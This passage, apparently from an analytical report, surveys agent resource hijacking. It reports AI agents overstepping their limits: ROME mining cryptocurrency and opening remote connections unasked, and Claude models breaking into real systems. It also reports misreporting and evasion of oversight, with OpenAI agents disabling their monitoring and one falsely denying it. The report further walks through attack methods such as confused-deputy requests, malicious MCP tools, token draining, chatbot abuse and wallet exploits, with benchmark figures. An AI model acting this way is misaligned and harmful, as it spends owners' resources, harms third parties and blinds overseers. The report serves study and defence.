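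The attacker's worst problem is probably exposure, because whoever controls the server can read every request, including the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the history of its work. Three security companies obtained the unpublished plans of tools this way. In Zenity's case, the Codex user revealed even more, because the agent's requests included a GitHub username and a project name, which Zenity traced to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the operator.

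Most owners of open servers will never check them for misuse. Clark notes that the owner of an exposed server is by definition not watching it, and that an owner who did look would see a busier machine and an open port, with no hint of an attack. The contents of the requests would reveal far more to anyone who read them. The risk to the attacker comes mainly from decoys, which are hard to tell from real servers. The operators who sent Symantec their entire instructions had mistaken a decoy for a real server.

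An owner who reads the requests sent to a hijacked model could also try to run tools on the user's computer. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, described a decoy that someone had added to a supply of "free" models without realizing what it was. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the SANS article, the decoy then received a real session from a coding agent, including its history, the contents of files and a list of the tools on the user's computer. The decoy didn't trigger any of those tools, but a hostile owner might have tried, since a coding agent acts on the answers it gets from the model.

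## How an agent can be made to spend its owner's resources for a stranger

The hijackers described so far needed a working key or a server that anyone could use. A stranger who can send instructions to someone else's agent needs neither, because an agent that refuses to reveal its API key will often still use the key for the stranger. Each step of the job can look like the agent's normal work.

### The confused deputy

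Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on the compiler's use, Tymshare let it write files in a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the place for the debugging output. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote over the billing records.

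Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the person running it, and no way to specify which one it was using at each step. Blocking the billing file by name would not have been enough, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a "capability," a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user with no rights to the billing file would have no capability for it.

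*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or agent and a resource it may use, a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource at a user's request and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own access.

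This definition leaves out the purpose of the request. An employee with permission to run jobs on the company's processors could have the agent train a model for a private business. Both pairs are in R, but the company would still consider the training misuse. Zeng and colleagues, who named agent resource hijacking, also consider what the owner allows the resource to be used for and who benefits.

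Agents are harder to protect than Tymshare's compiler, which followed fixed rules. An agent's decisions depend on the wording of what it has read and can vary between runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that authority may pass through several agents and services, and that an attacker's request can arrive inside an email or document. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can check which program is calling but not what the user asked for.

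Much agent software does little to prevent this. Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes giving an agent a tool from approving each use of it. A customer-support agent may need a tool for issuing refunds, but if the software accepts any amount and recipient the model supplies, the model in effect decides who gets paid, possibly based on text a stranger wrote. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined the default settings of four widely used systems for building or connecting agents. Three met none of its eight requirements for identity and authorization, and MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, met some. These findings come from scripted agents, code inspection and written specifications, so they indicate what the software would allow once a model is misled, but not how often models are misled.

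### ResourceHijackBench

Zeng and colleagues measured how often agents comply with such requests. They published the study in August 2026 and included tests from September in a later revision. Their test set, ResourceHijackBench, covers the six kinds of resource described earlier, from computing hardware to communication channels.

A language model wrote 50 scenarios for each category, 300 in all. Each scenario specified the resource, its normal use, the attacker's goal, an innocent-looking cover task, and the signs that the agent had used the resource. The model also wrote three versions of each request, 900 in total. In a third of them the attacker asked directly, in another third the aim was implicit, and the rest relied on settings or context that persisted from earlier.

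Each test ran in an isolated workspace, where local programs simulated services such as model APIs, code repositories and company chat. The programs logged what the agent did, because an agent may report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. Fixed checks on these logs determined the outcome where possible, and a language model judged the remaining cases.

The main tests used OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, with four models. In a paired comparison, the resource, goal and tools stayed the same, but the attacker asked either for the resource itself or for control over it.

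| Model | Success when asking for the resource | Success when asking the agent to use it | Hijacking requests blocked on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | about 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | about 9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | about 1% |

The difference between requests for a key and requests for work that used the key ranged from 62.4 to 84.0 percentage points. This is the study's most convincing result because only the form of the request changed. The models evidently treated the first kind as suspicious and the second as routine.

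The last column is each model's attack failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures in which the model refused, asked for confirmation or otherwise raised a safety concern. Attackers succeeded least often against Gemini-3.5-Flash, but it also raised such concerns least often. In 83.3% of the failed attacks, it simply never used the resource. A version better at finishing tasks might therefore be easier to hijack.

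The researchers also ran the tests on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both systems. Attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time on Codex and 84.1% on OpenClaw. Attacks on credentials succeeded about 92% of the time on both, but Codex did much better at protecting identities and computing hardware. The researchers had turned off Codex's requests for human approval and given it unrestricted access within the test environment, so its figure applies to an agent working without supervision. A person approving each action might have stopped some of the attacks.

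Two trials outside the simulation also succeeded. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent used its model API to run an evaluation for an outsider and returned the results without revealing its API key. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging app, an agent further trained a model for an outsider on the graphics processors it had access to. The researchers had set up and controlled both agents, so there was no outside victim. The trials show that the attack can work through real services, but two successes chosen as case studies don't give a success rate.

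### How much the simulation shows

It is unclear how an agent in these tests could have known it was dealing with a stranger. It received one message, with no verified information about the sender. OpenClaw normally works for the person who installed it, so the agent could reasonably have assumed that an unlabeled request came from its owner. Some of the requests may have revealed that the sender was an outsider. To the extent that they didn't, the high success rates reflect the lack of identity information more than the models' judgment. An agent in a real group chat may lack that information too, so the practical risk remains.

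The simulated services may also have been easier to misuse than real ones, because a real company might have a spending cap or an employee who notices an unfamiliar job on the processors. But each attacker in the study could send only one message, while a real attacker could keep trying with different wording.

The scoring was also biased. When the judging model, GPT-5.5, initially decided that an agent had behaved safely, the researchers had the case checked again, but they didn't describe a similar check for cases it marked as successful attacks. Corrections would therefore tend to raise the success rate. Because the fixed checks came first, this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, but it makes small differences between models less reliable.

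### ResGate

Zeng and colleagues also built a defense called ResGate, which checks a request before the agent starts work. A small language model first identifies the kind of resource involved and what the agent would do with it, such as check its status, use it up or transfer it. An ordinary program then checks a fixed list of permissions to see whether this requester may do that. The requester's identity comes from the login system, so a message that claims to be from the owner has no effect. The program rejects unclear requests.

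The researchers compared ResGate with three existing defenses on OpenClaw, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also ran 900 legitimate tasks to see how much useful work each defense prevented.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Safety policy added to the agent's instructions | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall | 55.1% | 65.4% |
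| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

AgentDoG made almost no difference. The safety policy and LlamaFirewall each stopped a sizable share of the attacks, but also prevented about a quarter of the work the agent would otherwise have completed. ResGate stopped more attacks and prevented less of that work.

The defense was much weaker at protecting private information, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. The permission list allowed the attackers only to check a resource's status, so the successful attacks must have passed because the small model misclassified the requests. Presumably it classified reading and summarizing private documents as ordinary office work. LlamaFirewall let through fewer of these attacks (50.3%), but the agent completed only 42.0% of normal tasks involving private information when using it.

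The small drop in completion of normal tasks, from 90.4% to 89.3%, also combines larger changes in opposite directions. Completion fell from 95.3% to 78.0% for tasks that used communication channels and rose from 85.3% to 97.3% for tasks that used computing hardware. A filter that can only reject requests shouldn't help an agent complete more of them, so something else probably differed between the tests. In the ResGate test, each normal request came with a verified username, which may have made the agent more willing to proceed.

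The identity data also made the test unusually easy, because every attacker was anonymous and every normal request came from a verified owner with full permissions. A much simpler rule that rejected all requests without a verified name would have stopped every attack and allowed every normal task. The test did not include colleagues with partial permissions or members of the public with legitimate questions, both of whom real organizations deal with.

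An attacker who steals an authorized user's login would also get that user's permissions. The small model records the purpose of a request, but the permission check doesn't use it, so an authorized employee could still train a personal model on the company's processors.

The researchers tested ResGate by applying its check to the 750 requests that had already succeeded, rather than rerunning the attacks with it in place. They counted every request that passed as another success. The reported rates imply that ResGate blocked about 540 of them. This is a reasonable way to estimate its effect, but it doesn't show what attackers would do once they knew about the check.

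### Extra work from a malicious tool

ResGate examines only the request that starts a task, so it would miss instructions that reach the agent later. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studies instructions that come from one of the agent's own tools. Developers share tens of thousands of tools that agents can use through MCP. In the study, a malicious tool did its advertised job but also got the agent to answer a question for the tool's maker. The user still received an answer to the original request, and neither the agent nor the tool exceeded its permissions.

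The researchers gave agents tasks from two standard test sets while the tool supplied questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tried four models and three agent programs, with some tools running on the user's machine and others on remote servers. They ran all the experiments on systems they controlled.

The average success rate of 77.25% in the paper's summary covers only DeepSeek, across three setups and two sets of user tasks, although it seems to cover the whole experiment. When the researchers compared all four models in one agent program, the rate ranged from 43.62% for Gemini to 75.61% for GPT-4o, averaging about 63%. These figures are the share of diverted questions that the models answered correctly. The same models score between 81% and 89% on MMLU in their developers' reports, and random guessing would get about 25%.

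Each diverted question generally used more than 6,000 tokens and added an average of 18.62% to the cost of the user's task. Much of the token use was input, because the agent had to process its existing context along with the new question. At the Claude Opus 5.5 input price, 6,000 tokens cost 2.4 cents, while sending a short multiple-choice question directly to the model would cost a fraction of a cent. The victim loses far more than the attacker gains. An attacker would need a very popular tool to make the attack worthwhile, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether agents could do more complicated work this way.

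An owner would have trouble spotting the extra work from the bill because token use already varies a lot as agents take different routes through the same task. With Qwen, average use on one set of tasks was lower during the attack than without it. The average delay was about three seconds, and two security scanners could not distinguish the malicious tool from a clean one.

In the paper's tests, a language model could often detect the attack by looking for signs of it in the record of each finished session, although the paper calls the attack "practically undetectable" by existing code checks and monitoring. For one combination of model and agent program, the reviewing model caught 96% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean sessions. It caught only about 39% when several agents had worked together, because the records were more complicated. When asked more generally about unnecessary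 work, it caught nearly every attack but also flagged about 81% of clean sessions, which would make the warnings useless to most owners.

### Tools that waste an agent's budget

Other researchers have studied attacks that make an agent do useless work. Early attacks tried to make a model give a very long answer to a single request, according to the survey in *Clawdrain* (2026). In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues instead tested a malicious tool server that kept an agent making tool calls while the user still got the right answer. They counted the tokens the agent produced and recorded separately whether it completed the user's task.

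AIgazine's *Researchers uncover stealth attack* reports that some tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens and resource use rose by as much as 658 times. The multiple is large partly because the original tasks were short. If both figures describe the same task, it normally needed only about 90 tokens of output. At the Claude Opus 5.5 output price, 60,000 tokens cost $1.20, so a company running thousands of such tasks would pay thousands of dollars. The attack also used up GPU memory and slowed other jobs on the same machines.

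MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers these attacks, which are a form of denial of wallet. But they affect how an owner should look for hijacking, because they show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the agent spent its budget properly. *Clawdrain* examines the same problem in add-on skills for OpenClaw and notes that earlier studies provide little evidence from actual deployments.

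### Support chatbots used as free models

Outside the laboratory, the simplest cases involve company chatbots that answer questions unrelated to the company's business. In late 2023, people used a California car dealer's chatbot to write Python programs for fluid-flow equations, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3000 Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT, and some visitors hoped to use ChatGPT for free.

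The same thing happened in March 2026 to Pepper, a chatbot that customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle can use to place orders. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that people discovered it would answer difficult programming questions. A developer, Maksim Soltan, then worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers, which let other programs use the chatbot directly. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a popular coding tool and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed the chatbot to stop this, but by then the project had 824 stars on GitHub. Hou and colleagues found hundreds of other projects that repackage free AI access.

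Pepper's first users barely had to persuade it, since it answered questions outside its job. Soltan and Dezendorf bypassed the chat window, but no one had to steal a password or key. The formal definition of a confused deputy doesn't fit well, because anyone could use Pepper and the users lacked only permission to use it as a programming assistant.

Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought using the chatbot this way was unlikely to violate the main US computer-crime law, because it was free and open to the public. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, though it would struggle to prove how much it lost. Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots carried more legal risk, because they could help establish intent. Dezendorf said the practice was "definitely not legal."

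Chipotle reacted more quickly than Amazon. CX Foundation (2026) reported later that month that people were also using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for unrelated work and that Amazon had not tightened the assistant's limits.

Heavy automated use can cost a company much more than a few off-topic questions do. *Protecting against token theft*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes an attack on April 12, 2026 against the chatbot that answers questions about Vercel's documentation. Traffic rose to about ten times its normal level and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel calculated that this rate would have cost more than $10,000 a day.

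That works out to about half a cent per request, far below the $2 that Vercel says one prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of requests over two days, whereas the peak rate, sustained for two days, would have produced about 3.7 million. At half a cent each, the requests would have cost about $5,000 at most, even if none had been blocked. Vercel sells the software it used to stop the attack, so it benefits from the more alarming figures. Still, the traffic shows that someone thought a documentation chatbot was worth hijacking on a large scale.

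### Agents that held money

Some agents control cryptocurrency wallets and can send funds without human approval. Several have lost money to strangers. The agent was not always tricked, although news reports often say it was.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, on March 18, 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that an attacker allegedly got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent instructions to transfer the funds. The agent's operator said publicly that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation," according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), but the same article suggests that the attacker coaxed AIXBT through social media posts. *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss*, published by the AI security vendor PointGuard AI, also attributes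 the loss to outside messages and rules out a break-in.

The operator's account is more credible, because the operator had access to the system and the account fits the decision to pause the dashboard and replace the keys. No detailed technical report was available at the time to settle the matter. If the operator is right, the controls failed and AIXBT followed instructions that arrived through the channel it was supposed to trust, so training it to be more suspicious of strangers might not have helped. A defense like ResGate would have failed too if the dashboard had identified the intruder as the owner.

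In a case closer to persuasion, an X user got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to trigger a transfer out of a wallet on May 4, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while another headline in the database gives $200,000. Bankr said about 80% of the money had come back and the rest was in dispute.

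CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that whoever controls an X account also controls its Bankr wallet, so Bankr's software treated Grok's public text as authority to spend. No one stole the wallet's private key, but CryptoSlate's review indicates that the attacker had first expanded what the wallet could do. Grok may have been easy to persuade, but the more serious weakness was that it routinely answers strangers in public and Bankr accepted those answers as payment orders. The case is very close to Hardy's compiler, except that the authority to spend came from a different company's software.

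Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent, gave its money to a stranger on X in February 2026 without being hacked or needing much persuasion. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, worth about $300, to pay for a relative's medical treatment. The agent instead sent all 52.4 million of its own LOBSTAR coins. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values them at roughly $441,000, and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* at around $250,000 on paper. Both figures are market valuations, and selling that many coins at once would probably have brought in less.

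The agent's creator, Nik Pash, blamed a technical fault. He said the agent lost its record of what it owned after a session reset and mistook its whole holding for coins it had just bought. The stranger's appeal explains why the agent sent any coins, but the amount was the agent's own mistake.

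## When AI agents take the resources themselves

When a stranger talks an agent into spending its owner's budget, the agent is using resources it already had. Agents have also tried to get resources that nobody gave them. In most documented cases, a person told them to, and the agents added speed and persistence. In a few cases, mostly at the companies that build the models, nobody had asked the agent to take anything.

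### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On September 8, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an intrusion from the second quarter of that year. The intruder broke into one organization's cloud infrastructure and deployed AI agents there, which collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organizations in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the intruder was probably after money and set up the agents using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and written playbooks.

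The agents did the scanning and harvesting. They diagnosed problems and carried on, and they changed IP addresses without an operator telling them to. Their traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate to the systems that received it. According to CyberInsider, the six hours covered building the operation as well as launching it, which leaves even less time for a person to have directed each step.

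The person was involved mostly at the beginning, when they chose the aim, got into the cloud account, prepared the playbooks and started the agents. This fits the definition of autonomous misuse because the agents carried out most of the steps, although they didn't decide to steal anything.

This evidence is better than the decoy servers' records because it comes from a real victim. Mandiant traced the campaign, and its investigators evidently saw the agents' instructions and the results, since Google describes both. The intruder used the victim's cloud, benefiting from the good reputation of its network addresses, and took the credentials, which could give access to more accounts.

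The agents collected thousands of credentials, but many may no longer have worked. Almost all of the AI keys that Fishbein found on VirusTotal were dead. Thieves have also used ordinary scripts to harvest credentials in bulk for years. Google told reporters that the techniques were not new and that the operation's speed and independence were what mattered. Ordinary scripts tend to stop or keep failing when they hit an error the programmer didn't expect. If an agent can fix such errors, the criminal doesn't have to supervise it.

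Google also found an exposed server running a separate AI-driven reconnaissance platform called "Recon." CyberInsider reports that it later appeared as a working dashboard that could organize and check more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. That figure is not from the six-hour campaign. The dashboard more closely resembles the stage of the resale trade when stolen credentials are tested.

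Google's John Hultquist told The Hacker News that he expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). At the time, Google distinguished this campaign from a fully autonomous attack, and had not seen anyone go from finding a flaw to exploiting it against real targets without human involvement. An alleged Chinese espionage group had used Gemini to design a system for the early stages of an intrusion, but had only tried to build it when Google disabled the group's accounts.

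### The espionage campaign of 2025

Ten months earlier, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the AI automated 80% to 90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

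The attackers broke into only a small number of the targets. People chose the targets and made a handful of later decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and what data to take. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as a piece of work. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done 99.5% of the steps, but the person has picked the target and decided whether to steal from it. A person can therefore keep close control of an intrusion even when the agent does a high percentage of the work. The hours of human attention each intrusion needs would be a more useful measure for estimating how many intrusions one operator can run at once.

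PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were skeptical. A common complaint was that Anthropic had not released technical evidence, such as the attackers' addresses and files, that would let other defenders check its account. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in being seen as the maker of a very capable model and as a company that catches abuse, though admitting that spies had used its product was not good publicity.

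Anthropic could read what the attackers asked Claude to do and how Claude answered, but it could see less of what happened inside the victims' networks. Google's Mandiant started with evidence from a victim's cloud and worked back to what the attacker had done. Anyone judging how autonomous an attack was would ideally have both kinds of record.

The attackers' aims also differed. The 2025 group was spying, and Claude stole credentials to reach information. Nothing about the campaign suggests that the group wanted the victims' computing power, so it is evidence about autonomous misuse but only weak evidence about resource hijacking. The 2026 intruder, by contrast, used a victim's cloud as the base for the whole operation.

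### What Google found in November 2026

On November 16, Google reported on a system it called exploit_agent. Google's analysts believe it carried out the first attack run by AI from start to finish, with no person involved, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

When a company releases a software update, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the difference may reveal the flaw it fixes. Customers who haven't installed the update are still exposed. Exploit_agent makes this comparison continuously for widely used web software, drafts an attack on the apparent flaw, and launches the attack itself. It uses both leading commercial models and models running on its operator's own machines.

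Google's researchers found it on an exposed server, along with data taken from victims and tools for guessing passwords and installing backdoors. The victim data suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google describes the operators as Russian-speaking based on comments in the code, which are weak evidence of where they live or whom they work for. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes one such comment telling the user to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat." That sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so an AI model may have written part of the system.

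The stolen data shows that somebody broke into real systems, but exploit_agent may not have carried out every break-in unaided, because the same server held tools that a person could have used by hand. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked.

Google's label also implies less autonomy than the headlines do. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5," in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Presumably "no human in the loop" means that nobody approves individual attacks, while the operator sets up the system, supplies the keys and collects the results. If so, exploit_agent was more autonomous than the 2025 espionage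 campaign, in which people repeatedly stepped in to make decisions.

Exploit_agent is also not clearly a case of resource hijacking. The comment about keys shows it was meant to use paid model accounts, but neither Otto nor Riley reports whose accounts they were. One of the tools on the server removed backdoors left by rival attackers. Cryptojackers do this to keep a victim's processor to themselves, but other intruders also have reasons to shut out competitors, and Google found stolen data on the server.

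The report's other cases involve less autonomy. An intruder in the US aerospace sector used CAIRN, a free program that coordinates several agents for security testing. Another actor adapted a similar program, PentAGI, and used it from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organizations in Asia for weaknesses. Riley says such programs are automating "discrete steps" of live intrusions, which leaves the rest to people.

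CAIRN appeared again a week later. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that spent a day failing to break in, then succeeded through a previously unknown flaw in an AI application for medical imaging. Agents can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the tokens, while a human attacker might have moved on to an easier target.

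Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, treats ARTEX and similar agent programs as a category of their own. It advises defenders on what it calls "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use them.

Speed is the best-supported part of Google's warning. Hultquist said attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale." In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to produce working attacks. Four days after the disclosure, GreyNoise saw a campaign that it believes used language models to write its attacks. The campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and the attackers controlled one company's network within minutes.

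Other numbers in the coverage are harder to connect to agents. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026. The monthly count had been 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. But it includes all exploited zero-days, whether or not the attackers used AI. Exploit_agent wouldn't add to it, because it works from published fixes.

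A large number of attacks can also overstate the threat. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public on October 21, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. Google also says that agents running without restrictions leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. It expects AI-written attacks to fail less often and agents to become harder to detect as the tools improve.

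Google changed its position between September and November partly because its researchers happened to find exploit_agent, whose operators had left their server open to the internet. More careful operators may have been running something similar before September. The two reports show that such systems were in use by late 2026, but not that the practice began that autumn.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked

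In all those cases, a person wanted the harm. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the clearest public example of an agent taking computing power without being told to. The paper is the technical report on ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. An agent must run real code to learn to use tools, so the team built a system to run that code safely. One program requests practice sessions, another runs each session in its own sandbox (an isolated workspace), and a third manages the information passing between the model and the sandbox.

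Alibaba Cloud's firewall began reporting security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

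The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining. In another episode, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The agent had not been asked to do either of these things and didn't need to do them to complete its tasks. The team described the behavior as a side effect of training an agent to use tools by trial and error. They judged current models badly underdeveloped in safety and controllability, and added training material meant to correct the problem.

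ROME's developer owned the processors and had set them aside for training. ROME used them for something the developer hadn't authorized, which raised the cost of training. This still counts as resource hijacking, even though ROME didn't take computing power from an outsider.

The team's explanation doesn't make clear why training would have strengthened mining, since training rewards the agent for finishing its tasks and mining coins wouldn't help it finish a programming exercise. The agent may have been imitating text it was trained on. Models learn from public text that includes many descriptions of intruders who get into a server and install a miner, and an agent exploring a server might reproduce that pattern without having any use for the money. The agent could also have carelessly installed contaminated software that did the mining. The researchers' logs show that the agent started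 the actions that led to the traffic, which makes an outside intruder less likely but doesn't establish which of these explanations is correct.

It would help to know where the coins were meant to go. An account number copied from a public example would suggest imitation, while one belonging to an identifiable person would again raise the suspicion of an intruder. It would also help to know what fraction of runs showed the behavior, not just that several did.

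The alert came from a firewall, and the measurements the team used to follow the training had shown nothing wrong. Even the people who had built the agent and kept its records at first mistook its behavior for an outside attack. An ordinary company that found unexplained mining in its cloud would very likely make the same assumption, and might never check what its own agents had been doing at the time.

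### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI's record is longer, but it is less clearly about agents taking resources. In July 2026 one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Mancini calls this the first case of OpenAI models going beyond their instructions and hiding what they had done. California's attorney general later sued, accusing OpenAI of disregarding public safety, and the company pointed to the technical report it had published on the incident. Otto notes that the agent didn't appear to have specific targets.

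In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one of the six, in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient."

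OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

The 19 include acts other than resource theft. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That was a serious intrusion into a government system, but it doesn't mean the agent used up the portal's computing power or spent its money. An agent that rewrites a statement of its obligations doesn't take anyone's resources either.

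On October 20, OpenAI described two cases that bear on why an agent might go beyond its task. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning an agent trying too hard to finish its work, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Nobody lost any resources in either case, but the same behavior could lead to resource hijacking if a spending limit or a shortage of processors stood in an agent's way.

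The published incidents may be a small part of what happened. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, and that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. Episodes under review are not confirmed incidents, and the same unwanted behavior can appear thousands of times in a single training run. Without a breakdown, which OpenAI and Anthropic could publish, readers can't tell from the total how often agents took computing power, credentials or money.

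### Anthropic's security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four occasions on which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been given a task that pointed them toward breaking in, and the testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

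The models were instructed to attack something, and the people who ran the tests made the original mistake about the target. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had seen signs that their surroundings were real, discounted them, and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Anthropic could have protected its reputation better by blaming only the configuration error, so its harsher judgment is fairly credible. But it was still assessing its own product. An outside reviewer would need the models' full records to decide how strong the signs were that the situation was real, and whether a careful human tester would have stopped.

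In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anyone who installed it would have run the model's code on their own computer, which comes closer to taking a resource than the other break-ins do. But the package was a way to get into systems for the test. The assessment describes unauthorized access, and saying that Claude was acquiring computing power for itself would be a stretch.

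The ROME and Claude incidents therefore raise different concerns. ROME took computing power though no task called for it. This happened at one developer, and the reasons are still unclear. Claude had a harmful-looking task and permission that didn't extend to real systems, but it either missed that limit or gave it too little weight. Better sandboxes would have prevented the damage in both cases. A clearer instruction might have helped with Claude, but there was no instruction about mining to clarify for ROME.

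### Can models obtain money and computing power?

Incidents show what agents did in particular circumstances. Researchers have also tested whether models can acquire resources when told to, which measures ability rather than inclination.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in April 2025. The benchmark measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. The model would have to obtain its own weights, run them on another computer, pay for that computer, and avoid being shut down. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks that cover these abilities, grouped into 20 families.

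Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest version of each task. The models could rent and set up machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other financial services require and to keep copies of an agent running reliably.

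Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

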